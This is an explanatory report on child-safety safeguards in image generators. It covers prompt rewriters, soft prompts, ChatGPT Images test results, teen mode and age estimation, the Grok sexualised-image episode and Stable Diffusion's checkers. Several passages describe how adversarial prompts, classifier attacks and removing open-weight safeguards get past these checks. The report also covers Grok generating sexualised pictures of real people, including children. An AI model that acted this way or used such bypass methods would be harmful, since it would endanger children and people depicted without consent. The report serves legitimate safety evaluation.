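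When Lee and colleagues put SPOT's rewritten prompts through SPOT again, it changed about 22% of them a second time. With the smallest language model they tried, the unsafe rate on CoProV2 was 12%, compared with 2% for the best larger ones, so a cheap toy that rewrites prompts with a very small model might be much less safe.

### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a list of numbers that the software adds to every request. The list doesn't correspond to any word, and training has adjusted it to make pictures safer.

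Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PromptGuard*, trained soft prompts on pairs of pictures, one unsafe and one edited to be safe. In simplified form, the training minimises

loss = (1 − λ) · E_safe − λ · E_unsafe

where E is the generator's error in estimating the noise added to each picture. Lowering the loss makes the generator better at the safe picture and worse at the unsafe one, but only the soft prompt changes. A larger λ puts more weight on avoiding the unsafe picture. Harmless examples, trained separately, help protect ordinary requests.

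The researchers made separate soft prompts for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content, then combined the four. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this cut the average unsafe rate from 39.2% to 5.8%, or to 6.2% when measured with LlavaGuard. The two measurements differed more for violence, which fell from 30% to 5% on the first and from 44% to 12% with LlavaGuard. Disturbing pictures fell from 20% to 5% on the first and from 16% to 2% with LlavaGuard. Generation took almost no extra time, whereas POSI made it more than four times slower.

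PromptGuard applies the same correction to every prompt, whether it asks for a haunted house or a birthday cake. Yuan and colleagues found only a small loss on harmless prompts, but in Lee and colleagues' test on version 1.5, PromptGuard raised FID from 32.3 to 46.4.

Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, added a gate to deal with this. A small classifier gives each prompt a risk score γ between 0 and 1, and the software multiplies the soft prompt by it:

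v′ = γ · v

The average score was 0.99 for unsafe prompts and 0.07 for harmless ones, so a harmless prompt, such as one for a birthday cake, gets only a slight correction. PromptSafe's unsafe rate was 2.4%, compared with 6.2% for PromptGuard in the same test. PromptSafe is trained on 572 pairs of unsafe prompts and safe rewrites, so it needs no training pictures.

Neither method is designed to make images suitable for young children. A developer could presumably train a soft prompt for this on scary and friendly versions of the same scene, but it would be hard to inspect because a soft prompt is a list of numbers. A parent can read a rewritten prompt such as "a friendly, colourful house on a sunny hill" and see what changed.

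### Telling the child about the change

Hosted services already rewrite prompts without telling users. In an experiment described in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), participants used DALL-E 3, which by default used GPT-4 to reword each request or add detail to it. This happened "silently and without user visibility", and nobody told the participants.

Changing a prompt without telling the child lets them keep playing and avoids drawing their attention to what the system removed. But it can make the tool seem broken, and it can hide information that adults might need. If a child asks for a picture of someone hurting themselves, SPOT's instructions call for a cheerful scene instead, and nothing in the system alerts a parent to the request.

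*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of whether people want to see the hidden instructions given to language models, lists security as one argument against disclosure, because attackers could use the exact wording to get around safeguards. This is a fair reason to keep SPOT's full instructions private, but a much weaker reason to hide that a request was changed.

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested a more open design, which shows users an editable list of what the system has inferred they want. Participants found it easier to see whether the system had interpreted them correctly and to fix mistakes. A six-year-old can't manage a panel of text, but the system could say aloud, "I made the house friendly. Shall I add a pumpkin?" An app could show parents the original request and the new one. Any edits would have to go through the same checks,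 or users could undo the safeguard by editing the list.

### A rewriter can be misled

A rewriter is another model that can make mistakes, which people looking for prohibited pictures can try to exploit. Yuan and colleagues tested POSI on three sets of adversarial prompts. The average unsafe rate was 29%, compared with 60% without a safeguard and 2% with PromptGuard. POSI does not check the generated picture, so nothing blocks an unsafe picture that results from a bad rewrite.

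SPOT did better in Lee and colleagues' own test, where four kinds of adversarial prompt raised its unsafe rate only from 4% to between 5% and 6%. An attacker has to get past both the rewriter and the picture checker to have a prohibited picture accepted. If each failed 5% of the time independently, both would fail on only 0.25% of attempts. But the two models are closely related, so they may well fail on the same attacks. Lee and colleagues don't report a test in which the attacker adapts to both.

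Jing and colleagues tested an attack on the part that PromptSafe adds, altering the encoded prompts to confuse the classifier in its gate. The unsafe rate rose from 6.3% to 11.0%. Harmless pictures also matched their prompts less well, because the gate overcorrected some of them. Users of a hosted app don't have the access needed for this attack or for the tampering that Han and Lee simulated. An adult running an open-weight generator could just leave out the rewriter or the soft prompt.

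## ChatGPT Images: blocking and safe drawing in a hosted service

SPOT softens a risky request and always returns a picture, but ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, blocks some prompts outright. It draws an acceptable picture for many others that were meant to produce a prohibited one. People make 4 billion pictures a week with the company's image generators, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so even rare mistakes in blocking or drawing affect a lot of people.

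ChatGPT isn't a children's product. Its terms require users to be at least 13, and it has a separate mode for teenagers. But a six-year-old can easily use a parent's account, and presumably gets the limits meant for adults.

OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September 2026 and Images 2.6 in November. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the earlier model's risks and safeguards and gives detailed test results. These results may not hold exactly for version 2.6, which can also make short animations and has its own card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

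### Checks before and after drawing

OpenAI's first safeguard is to filter the training data with classifiers to prevent or reduce harmful and sensitive content, including sexual content involving minors. The card doesn't give the amount removed or mention gore. Friedrich and colleagues' experiment showed that filtering isn't enough on its own.

When someone asks for a picture, a language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies. If the request breaks them, ChatGPT refuses and the image generator never runs. Unlike Imagination Tool's word list, a language model can consider the whole sentence, so it would almost certainly allow "a knight fights a dragon".

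A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks everything that goes into the generator. OpenAI trained it to reason about what the user intends and what the policies allow. Because it processes both text and pictures, it can judge a photograph and an instruction together. A photograph of a classmate is harmless, and so are the words "add a black eye" if the picture shows a cartoon pirate, but combining the two makes a realistic picture of an injured child. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the card for the previous version, lists checks on prompts and on uploaded pictures. The 2.5 card adds a combined analysis meant to catch malicious edits, the kind of request behind the mass misuse of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

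The same reasoning model checks the finished picture before the user sees it, and blocks it if it breaks the rules. Because one model does both checks, it may make the same mistake twice. For example, if it doesn't detect a kind of cruelty in the prompt, it may also miss it in the picture.

A hosted service can also review many requests from the same person. OpenAI describes this most fully for biological risks, where automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns of misuse and the company sometimes suspends accounts.

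OpenAI also labels the pictures with an invisible watermark called SynthID and metadata that records their origin. These labels can help a school or a parent establish that a disturbing picture of a real pupil came from an image generator, but they don't make pictures more suitable for children.

### Three outcomes

To test the whole system, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules, then sorted the results into three groups. Either the generator drew a safe picture, or the system blocked the request and showed nothing, or an unsafe picture got past every check. Images 2.5 comes in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. The first three columns of figures are for Sunburst:

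| Prompts | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe shown, Flare | Unsafe shown, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
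| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |

ChatGPT blocks almost nine in ten of the sexual prompts, but draws an acceptable picture for more than eight in ten of the violent ones. The card doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason is that a violent scene without the wounds still leaves something to draw, such as a battlefield, a castle or two people arguing, whereas a sexual prompt often asks for little besides the sexual content. OpenAI's rules probably also allow a good deal of violence, so many of the prompts written to break the rules may have produced pictures that weren't violent enough to break them.

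The card treats higher shares of both safe pictures and blocked requests as better. But only about 1% of results are unsafe, so one share can hardly rise unless the other falls. From Images 2.0 to Sunburst, the share of safe pictures rose from 75.2% to 77.0% and the share of blocked requests fell from 23.1% to 21.9%. With Flare, 79.4% of results were safe pictures and 19.2% were blocked requests. For violent prompts, Flare drew safe pictures 85.9% of the time, compared with 81.6% for Images 2.0, while the share of unsafe pictures stayed the same. OpenAI therefore seems to be moving slowly from refusing requests towards drawing something acceptable.

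These shifts were statistically significant for all the prompts together, but none of the differences in unsafe pictures was significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same prompts and counts only the prompts where their outcomes differ. It made 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number, so about three could look significant by chance. Twelve comparisons were significant, all of them for safe pictures or blocked requests.

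The unsafe pictures were too few to rank the models. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each area, but its rounded percentages for violence fit a set of 467, with three unsafe pictures from Sunburst and nine from Flare. Three failures in 467 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 1.9%. The sexual prompts fit a set of 193 with one failure, so Sunburst's rates of 0.52% for sexual prompts and 0.64% for violence don't show that it handles nudity better than violence.

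On those counts, a person who typed the sexual prompts would have seen 21 pictures, one of them unsafe. A person who typed the violent prompts would have seen 391, three of them unsafe, or about one in 130. Blocking so many sexual requests lowers the number of unsafe pictures, but it doesn't necessarily make the few that do appear safer. One unsafe picture is too little evidence to show that they are less safe than the pictures from the violent prompts.

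The "blocked" column is hard to interpret too. OpenAI calls it "unsafe generation blocked", but its definition covers every prompt that produced no picture, including those refused before the generator ran. If all of those prompts would have produced unsafe pictures, the blocks stopped about 95% of the unsafe pictures that Sunburst would otherwise have shown. The real figure could be a lot lower, because some of the prompts would have produced something harmless.

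An automated judge labeled the pictures as safe or unsafe, and OpenAI acknowledges that some labels may be wrong. The card doesn't identify the judge. If the judge resembles the reasoning model that guards the service, it will tend to miss the same unsafe pictures, and the measured unsafe share will be too low. Having people check a sample, especially of the pictures that both models passed, would help detect this.

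### From test prompts to real use

If each attempt independently had a 1.09% chance of producing an unsafe picture, 100 attempts would give a 67% chance of at least one. But the 1.09% is an average over different prompts, and the chance may differ when someone repeats a single prompt. Someone who copies a prompt that worked for a friend may get unsafe pictures far more often than 1.09% of the time.

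OpenAI points out that its prompts are deliberately difficult and don't reflect ordinary use. The number of people affected depends on how common such prompts are, which the company doesn't report. If users sent one such prompt for every thousand pictures they made, 4 billion pictures a week would mean 4 million of these prompts and, at Sunburst's rate, about 44,000 unsafe pictures. If such prompts were a hundred times rarer, there would still be more than 400 unsafe pictures a week.

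A fixed test set also can't include tricks that nobody has thought of yet. *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (B2B News, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Mindgard found altered prompts could make ChatGPT produce sexualised and graphically violent pictures, and that OpenAI said it had acted on the findings. According to Malwarebytes, OpenAI told the BBC that it uses multiple safeguards. Those reports came out in June 2026, before Images 2.5, so they don't contradict the September figures, but they show why a low rate on known prompts doesn't guarantee a low rate on new ones.

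Two other hosted generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, illustrate the difference between blocking and safe drawing. Nano Banana Pro quietly changes prompts so that the pictures come out safer, while Seedream mostly either blocks a request or lets it through. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compares them on the T2ISafety benchmark, where Nano Banana Pro had a safe rate of 52% and Seedream 40%. When Seedream's filters failed, it tended to produce highly toxic or disturbing pictures instead of softened ones.

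This is a good argument for combining the two approaches. If a service shapes its pictures as well as blocking some, the ones its filters miss are more likely to be mild, and a child is much better off seeing a faintly sinister dragon than a mutilated one. Both generators did especially badly on violent and disturbing content, which fits the results from the open models. The percentages are of little use for comparing either generator with ChatGPT, because the prompts and judges were different.

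### Safe for whom?

OpenAI's test counts a picture as "safe" if it doesn't break the company's general rules, which were not written for six-year-olds. According to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible*, OpenAI's terms prohibit erotica and extremely gory images. They could well allow a knight driving a sword into a dragon with only a little blood, a haunted house, a corpse-like face in a dark window or a child running from a wolf.

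None of the nine areas in the test covers frightening pictures. Some of the most frightening prompts may fall under violence and gore, but the results don't separate them. The Sunburst figures therefore can't show how often ChatGPT would produce a picture that gives a young child nightmares.

A stricter standard could change the results a lot. Suppose that one in five of the "safe" pictures from violent prompts is still too violent for a six-year-old. The share of those prompts that give an unsuitable picture would then be

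0.2 × 83.1% + 0.64% ≈ 17%

instead of 0.64%. The one in five is invented, but a developer could measure the real figure by having people who know young children look at the same pictures again. It would cost little compared with training a model, and OpenAI already has the pictures.

The test leaves out children's most common requests, since every prompt was meant to produce something prohibited. An innocent request for a clown might return a grinning figure with too many teeth, and there would be no reason for the final check to block it. In an Images 2.6 animation, a friendly face can also turn into a monster halfway through, and a check that looked at only one frame would miss the change.

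A developer who builds a children's app on OpenAI's generator would therefore need more checks. SPOT's rewriting and its stricter picture check would be good additions. The card gives one set of results for each model, without separating ChatGPT from other developers' apps. The choice between Sunburst and Flare matters less than the standard, as the difference in their unsafe rates could be due to chance.

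### Harmless requests that get blocked

The 2.5 card includes no test for over-refusal. Such a test needs harmless prompts that resemble prohibited ones, such as a pupil's request for a medieval battle or a diagram of the human body. A generator that refused every request would be useless but would still score zero in the last column of OpenAI's results.

The missing refusal rate for harmless prompts could be high. In OVERT's tests, some generators refused more than 40% of harmless prompts even after rewording. OVERT deliberately collects difficult cases, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. But children's requests include many difficult cases, because children often ask for monsters, pirates, skeletons and sword fights.

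When prohibited requests are rare, most refusals can be mistakes even if the system wrongly blocks only a small share of harmless requests. Suppose that 100 requests in 100,000 resemble OpenAI's test prompts and that the system wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block about 22 of the 100 at Sunburst's rate, and it would also block 999 harmless requests, so almost 98% of all refusals would be mistakes. The 1% is again invented, but the example shows why a parent can't tell from the card's 21.9% whether a refusal means that the child asked for something bad.

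An unexplained refusal may also worry a child who has done nothing wrong. For a harmless request, drawing a slightly milder picture is a smaller mistake than drawing nothing. Requests about self-harm are an exception because an adult may need to know about them. OpenAI counts a self-harm prompt as a success whether ChatGPT blocks it or draws something safe, and its three outcomes don't include what the user is told.

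### Teen mode and pictures

In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promises stronger default protections in areas such as violence, self-harm, dangerous activities and explicit sexual or graphic content. This version adds settings, instructions and classifiers to the existing app and models. They apply to an account if the user gives an age from 13 to 17 or the system estimates that the user is under 18.

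Teenagers can't turn off the main setting, "Reduce sensitive content". OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* says the setting may make ChatGPT respond more cautiously to graphic violence or gore, risky viral challenges, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Presumably ChatGPT also refuses or softens more requests for gory pictures. However, the launch announcement sets no separate standard for generated pictures, and it's unclear whether teenagers get a stricter final check on pictures or only more cautious replies from the chatbot.

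One of the messages that introduce teen mode invites teenagers to "create images worth sharing". A new reminder warns them against uploading private or sensitive pictures, but it doesn't cover what the generator draws.

Parents who link their account to their teenager's can manage image generation, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain*. Turning it off would prevent frightening pictures, but it would also prevent every picture for homework. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, found that parents have to know about the controls, link the accounts and get the teenager's agreement, and that determined teenagers can easily get around the controls.

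Using one mode for everyone from 13 to 17 is also a compromise. A 17-year-old studying the First World War may need a picture of a trench that would upset some 13-year-olds. OpenAI hasn't published figures showing how graphic a picture the image generator allows in this mode. Since August it has been adding tests for users under 18 to its system cards. Its October card for two text models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section on these tests, but the Images 2.5 card, published three weeks after the teen launch, has none.

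### Estimating a user's age

A teen mode protects only the teenagers placed in it, and users can avoid it by entering a false birth date. In January 2026 OpenAI therefore said it would also estimate age automatically. A machine learning model uses the account's age, the user's stated age, when they are active, their patterns of use and their topics of conversation. A user who discusses homework every afternoon and is inactive during school hours seems to be a teenager, but could also be a teacher.

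The system can mistakenly leave a teenager with adult settings or put an adult in teen mode, which the adult can leave by proving their age to an outside verification company. Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Suppose that 5 in every 100 accounts registered to adults belong to minors. A model that finds 90% of those minors and misclassifies 5% of adults would move 4.5 minors and 4.75 adults into teen mode for every 100 accounts. More than half of the people moved would be adults, so a company that wants to avoid annoying them has a reason to wait for strong evidence. OpenAI may have set its threshold with this in mind, but it doesn't report error rates in the launch announcement.

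The most detailed outside test is reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after it. They used accounts with stated ages from 13 to 17, some linked to a parent's account, as well as accounts registered to 19-year-olds.

The accounts registered to adults never switched to teen mode during many days of testing, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The age model may do better on real users, because an account that a teenager has used for a year provides more data than a test account a few days old. But the tester had stated an age directly, which is about the strongest evidence a user can provide in a conversation.

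The same account status would determine any stricter limits on pictures, so a 13-year-old who registers as 19 or borrows a parent's account may get the adult image generator for as long as the account exists. Even if the service correctly estimated that a user was six, it would only give them a mode designed for teenagers.

The institute didn't test image generation, so its overall rating of "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 is based on conversations, parental alerts and other features. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others did badly. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to suggest help in more than a quarter of the cases where child psychiatrists had decided in advance that it should.

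Parental alerts could be especially useful for image requests, since a request for a picture of self-harm may be the first sign that something is wrong. ChatGPT can notify a linked parent about high-risk conversations. The institute set up more than a dozen new linked accounts and had testers explicitly discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. These tests produced no alerts, but longer testing over several weeks produced four.

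OpenAI reviewed a draft and replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less time and others for longer, and stood by its interpretation. The reply weakens the test somewhat, because the accounts linked for less time could never have produced an alert, but it doesn't explain why the others produced none. Neither OpenAI nor the institute established whether an image request can trigger an alert at all.

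The study has other weaknesses. Changes to the underlying model between the tests before and after the launch could explain some of the differences. All the testers were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the Youth AI Safety Institute didn't measure how closely its raters agreed. The institute also discloses in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that it takes money from industry, including from makers of products it evaluates, though it retains editorial control.

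### What companies disclose about child safety

OpenAI's card is more informative than the phrase "built-in content filters" on Stickerbox's product page. It names the layers of safeguards, gives failure rates and compares the system with the previous version. But it omits the test prompts, the full policy the judge applied and the share of failures each layer caught, so an outsider can't repeat the test or work out which safeguard a smaller company should copy first.

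Developers typically disclose only high-level descriptions of their safety mechanisms, according to *Position*, a paper by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) on preventing AI-generated sexual abuse material. Caution is reasonable because offenders work together to get around safeguards and would study a detailed account. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem how a company can describe its child-safety measures without helping offenders. They still want governments to require developers to disclose some facts, such as whether they filtered abuse material out of their training data, which a yes or no can answer without helping offenders much.

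The law also limits what a company can measure, because deliberately generating child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States, even to test a safeguard. Kale and colleagues report that developers either test harmless stand-ins, much as Creţu and colleagues did with glasses, or avoid such tests entirely. OpenAI's card mentions several stages of evaluation for high-risk categories involving minors but gives no results for them. A low unsafe rate for adult sexual content can't substitute for those results, because the two kinds of content need separate safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a tool for detecting such material.

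No such law prevents a company from testing whether its pictures frighten children. OpenAI could run a few thousand ordinary requests through teen mode and adult mode, have people rate the pictures for different ages, and publish the share of pictures that were unsuitable and the share of harmless requests that were refused. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, and describes new limits on practical weapons information for under-18s. Those limits concern information, not pictures of weapons such as a knight's sword.

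## Grok: mass misuse of a hosted image editor

From late December 2025, users had Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, turn photographs of real people, mostly women but also children, into sexualised pictures. Grok posted many of its pictures publicly on X, Musk's social network, so outsiders could count failures in real use, whereas OpenAI had measured ChatGPT's failures with its own prompts. Because Grok is a hosted model, xAI could have blocked the requests, checked the pictures and closed accounts from the start.

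### How it spread

The most detailed public timeline is in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report on whether the two companies broke Canadian privacy law. People could use Grok through a chatbot built into X, through xAI's own app and website, or by mentioning the @Grok account in a thread on X. In a public thread, everyone could see the account's answers. The account could make images from March 2025 and edit existing ones from about April. In July, xAI gave Grok a new image model that kept a person's face more recognisable after an edit.

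On 23–24 December, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the network, including other people's. The companies say they learned of the sexualised pictures and began investigating on 28 December. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million pictures, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

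The Commissioner's timeline lists no new image model between July and December, so a sudden change in what Grok could draw probably doesn't explain the surge. The button made editing easier and Musk's post publicised it, but they came too close together to separate their effects.

### Restrictions and retests

On 8 January, xAI stopped people without a paid X subscription from making pictures through the @Grok account. The companies told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that on the same day they also blocked the account from making sexualised pictures of identifiable people, and that on 14 January they extended the block to the app, the website and the chatbot within X.

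In a news report on 22 January, Conger and colleagues wrote that the account had largely stopped making bikini pictures but still made slightly less revealing ones. They also wrote that the restrictions didn't cover the app or website, where users could still make sexual content in private. This contradicts the companies' account, although blocking pictures of identifiable people could still leave other sexual content available.

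Removal was also slow. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised pictures of children that researchers had found were still public on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual pictures of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Users may have made some of these before the January restrictions, so the finding is better evidence of poor removal than of continued generation.

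X said in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada objected that the total that had halved was unclear, and xAI gave no figures for its app and website. By June, xAI had also improved its detection of minors and of requests to alter clothing, and further limited what non-paying users could make on the app and website.

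### Estimates of scale

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 pictures that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. Using AI-assisted analysis, it classed 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives these counts and the CCDH's total of 4.6 million pictures for the period. Applying the sample's proportions to that total gives about 3 million sexualised pictures, including about 23,000 that probably showed children.

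The counts are enough to work out the sampling error. For a share p in a sample of n pictures, the 95% range is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives 65.0% ± 0.7 percentage points for all sexualised pictures, or 2.97 to 3.03 million. For children, the range is proportionally wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range accounts for errors in classifying the pictures.

The CCDH's definition matters more than the sampling error. It counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so the total could include users who edited their own beach photographs. The group cautioned that it hadn't examined the original photographs or prompts, or determined whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so the 3 million is not a count of victims. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital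 Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 pictures of child sexual abuse, which treats an estimate of sexualised pictures as a confirmed minimum of illegal ones.

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 pictures from 1 to 7 January, then checked a selection by hand. Their cautious estimate was 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers an earlier week. It found that 2% of pictures showed someone who looked 18 or younger, according to Google's Gemini model, but that figure includes 18-year-olds and pictures that weren't sexualised.

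The best evidence from after the restrictions comes from Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery on X*. They collected 2 million public Grok conversations and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made a picture. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 in which a user had explicitly requested an intimate picture of a real person and Grok had made it. That is 3.05% of the conversations analysed, or 2.94% without the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person shown.

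| Period | Pictures or conversations checked | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December – 1 January | over 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| 29 December – 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised pictures of anyone | 65% |
| 1 – 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised pictures of women | at least 41% |
| 19 February – 27 March | 50,041 | Fulfilled requests for intimate pictures of real people | 3% |

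The 65% and 3% figures aren't comparable because the last count used a much narrower definition. Fontana and colleagues had no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether the rate rose or fell. The clearest sign of improvement is AI Forensics' follow-up, cited by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, in which the share of pictures with people in minimal clothing was close to 10% by 13–14 January.

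All these figures leave out private use. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, found that people had used the separate app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

### What a laboratory test would miss

A laboratory test can measure how often a safeguard fails, but not how many people will try to get around it. After a new button and a famous user's joke, the number of pictures rose fourteenfold within days, which no such test could have predicted.

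The 1,526 cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed came from 839 users, or 4.2% of those who had requested pictures. The 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active for 20%. If X had closed each account after its first confirmed case, it would have prevented up to 687 cases, or 45%. The true benefit could be larger, because the sample missed many conversations, or smaller, because people can open new accounts.

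These counts can't replace laboratory tests, though, because outsiders don't know how many requests Grok refused and so can't calculate its attack success rate. Perhaps Grok's filters were no easier to bypass than a competitor's and far more people tried, but the regulators' evidence suggests that weak safeguards were also a major cause of the misuse.

### Failures of the filters and decisions by the company

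The companies blamed "adversarial users" who deliberately got around the safeguards. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had filtered both requests and pictures before the episode and used lists of known child abuse images. Such lists are used to detect copies of known images, so they're little help against newly generated ones. xAI's rules already prohibited sexualising children and showing real people in a pornographic way, so where Grok made such pictures, the safeguards failed to enforce those rules.

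Many of the pictures may not have broken any rule. X didn't announce a ban on pictures of real people in revealing clothing until mid-January. The terms didn't seem to forbid sexualised pictures of people who had consented, and the companies had no process for checking consent. Even a classifier that enforced the rules perfectly would have let through any pictures they allowed.

The design of the product made the harm worse. The @Grok account was free to use until 8 January, and it posted the altered picture in the same thread as the request, where the person shown and anyone they knew might see it. xAI had assessed the privacy risks of Grok in general but not of the @Grok account, which it considered another way to reach the same features. The Commissioner disagreed, because a picture posted in public does a different kind of harm from one made in private. xAI had also rated the risk of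 occasional sexualised deepfakes as "low". According to Vergnolle, none of the three annual risk reports that X has produced under European law mentions Grok.

AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that Virginia's attorney general accuses the companies of deliberately removing standard safeguards to attract users, and argues that limiting pictures to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable". The company replies that it tests and adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. The subscription requirement sharply reduced the number of pictures, but all the cases that Fontana and colleagues found date from after it was introduced.

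### What this means for children's products

xAI never set Grok's safeguards for children, so the episode doesn't show how well a stricter, child-specific standard would resist misuse. It also concerns photographs of real people. A six-year-old who asks for a knight and a dragon faces a different risk, and none of the counts measures frightening pictures.

The case is more relevant to children as victims. A child could use a children's photo editor against a classmate, even if the product handles every written request well. The product would need to judge the photograph and the instruction together, as ChatGPT's combined check does. Imagination Tool and Stickerbox largely avoid this problem because children describe their pictures in words. Grok also shows that hosting a model protects people only if the company uses the control that hosting gives it. The companies introduced their main technical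 restrictions more than ten days after starting their investigation.

### Investigations and new laws

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada was quick to reach findings, publishing them in June. The Commissioner found that X and xAI had both broken privacy law, and rejected their argument that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate, because the companies had built the tool and offered it commercially. The companies disagreed with the findings and declined to suspend the image model, but they committed to annual outside audits and quarterly reports with statistics. The Commissioner didn't consider the matter resolved.

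Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the investigation was still open in October and had narrowed to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom set aside the duties on protecting children without making findings, after X fixed a problem that sometimes let accounts not verified as belonging to adults reach age-restricted pornography. That problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The British government also said in January that it would bring into force a 2025 law against creating intimate images of people without their consent.

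The European Commission's investigation of X was still undecided on 3 December, according to Vergnolle. A new EU ban had begun to apply on 2 December. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban covers AI systems sold for making non-consensual intimate pictures or child abuse material, and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent this. The second part could cover a general image generator such as Grok, but much will depend on which measures regulators accept as reasonable. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it could enforce the existing ones more vigorously.

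In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, according to AsiaOne. Three teenagers in Tennessee had already sued. One of them says that abusers used her school yearbook and homecoming photographs (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, has itself sued at least three users. In the first of those suits, filed in July, it accuses a South Carolina man of using Grok to make child abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Its parent company, SpaceX, put Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million in its stock-market filing, Clubic reports.

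## Stable Diffusion after release: safeguards on downloadable models

xAI could have changed Grok on its own servers at any time during the misuse. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, gave up that kind of control in 2022 when it let anyone download the model's weights. It could still decide which safeguards to release with the weights, and what to train the next version on.

### From a separate checker to filtered data

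The first release came with a second program, the Safety Checker. According to *HOSE* (2026), a paper on concept erasure, the checker examines each finished picture and replaces it with a black one if it finds prohibited content. It looks for sexual content but not violence, so it would allow even a very bloody picture of a knight beheading a dragon.

The generator finishes its picture before the checker runs, and works just as well without it. As with steering, a child using a hosted app can't switch the checker off, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can.

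With version 2.0, in November 2022, Stability AI moved the safeguard to the training data by filtering out pictures likely to be unsafe. The pictures came from LAION-5B, a huge web collection that contains "adult, violent and sexual content", according to Stability AI's model card for version 2.1. LAION, the non-profit that assembled the collection, provides a detector that scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. Stability AI set a strict threshold of 0.1 and removed pictures that scored higher. But the detector identifies adult content, so the filter did little about violence.

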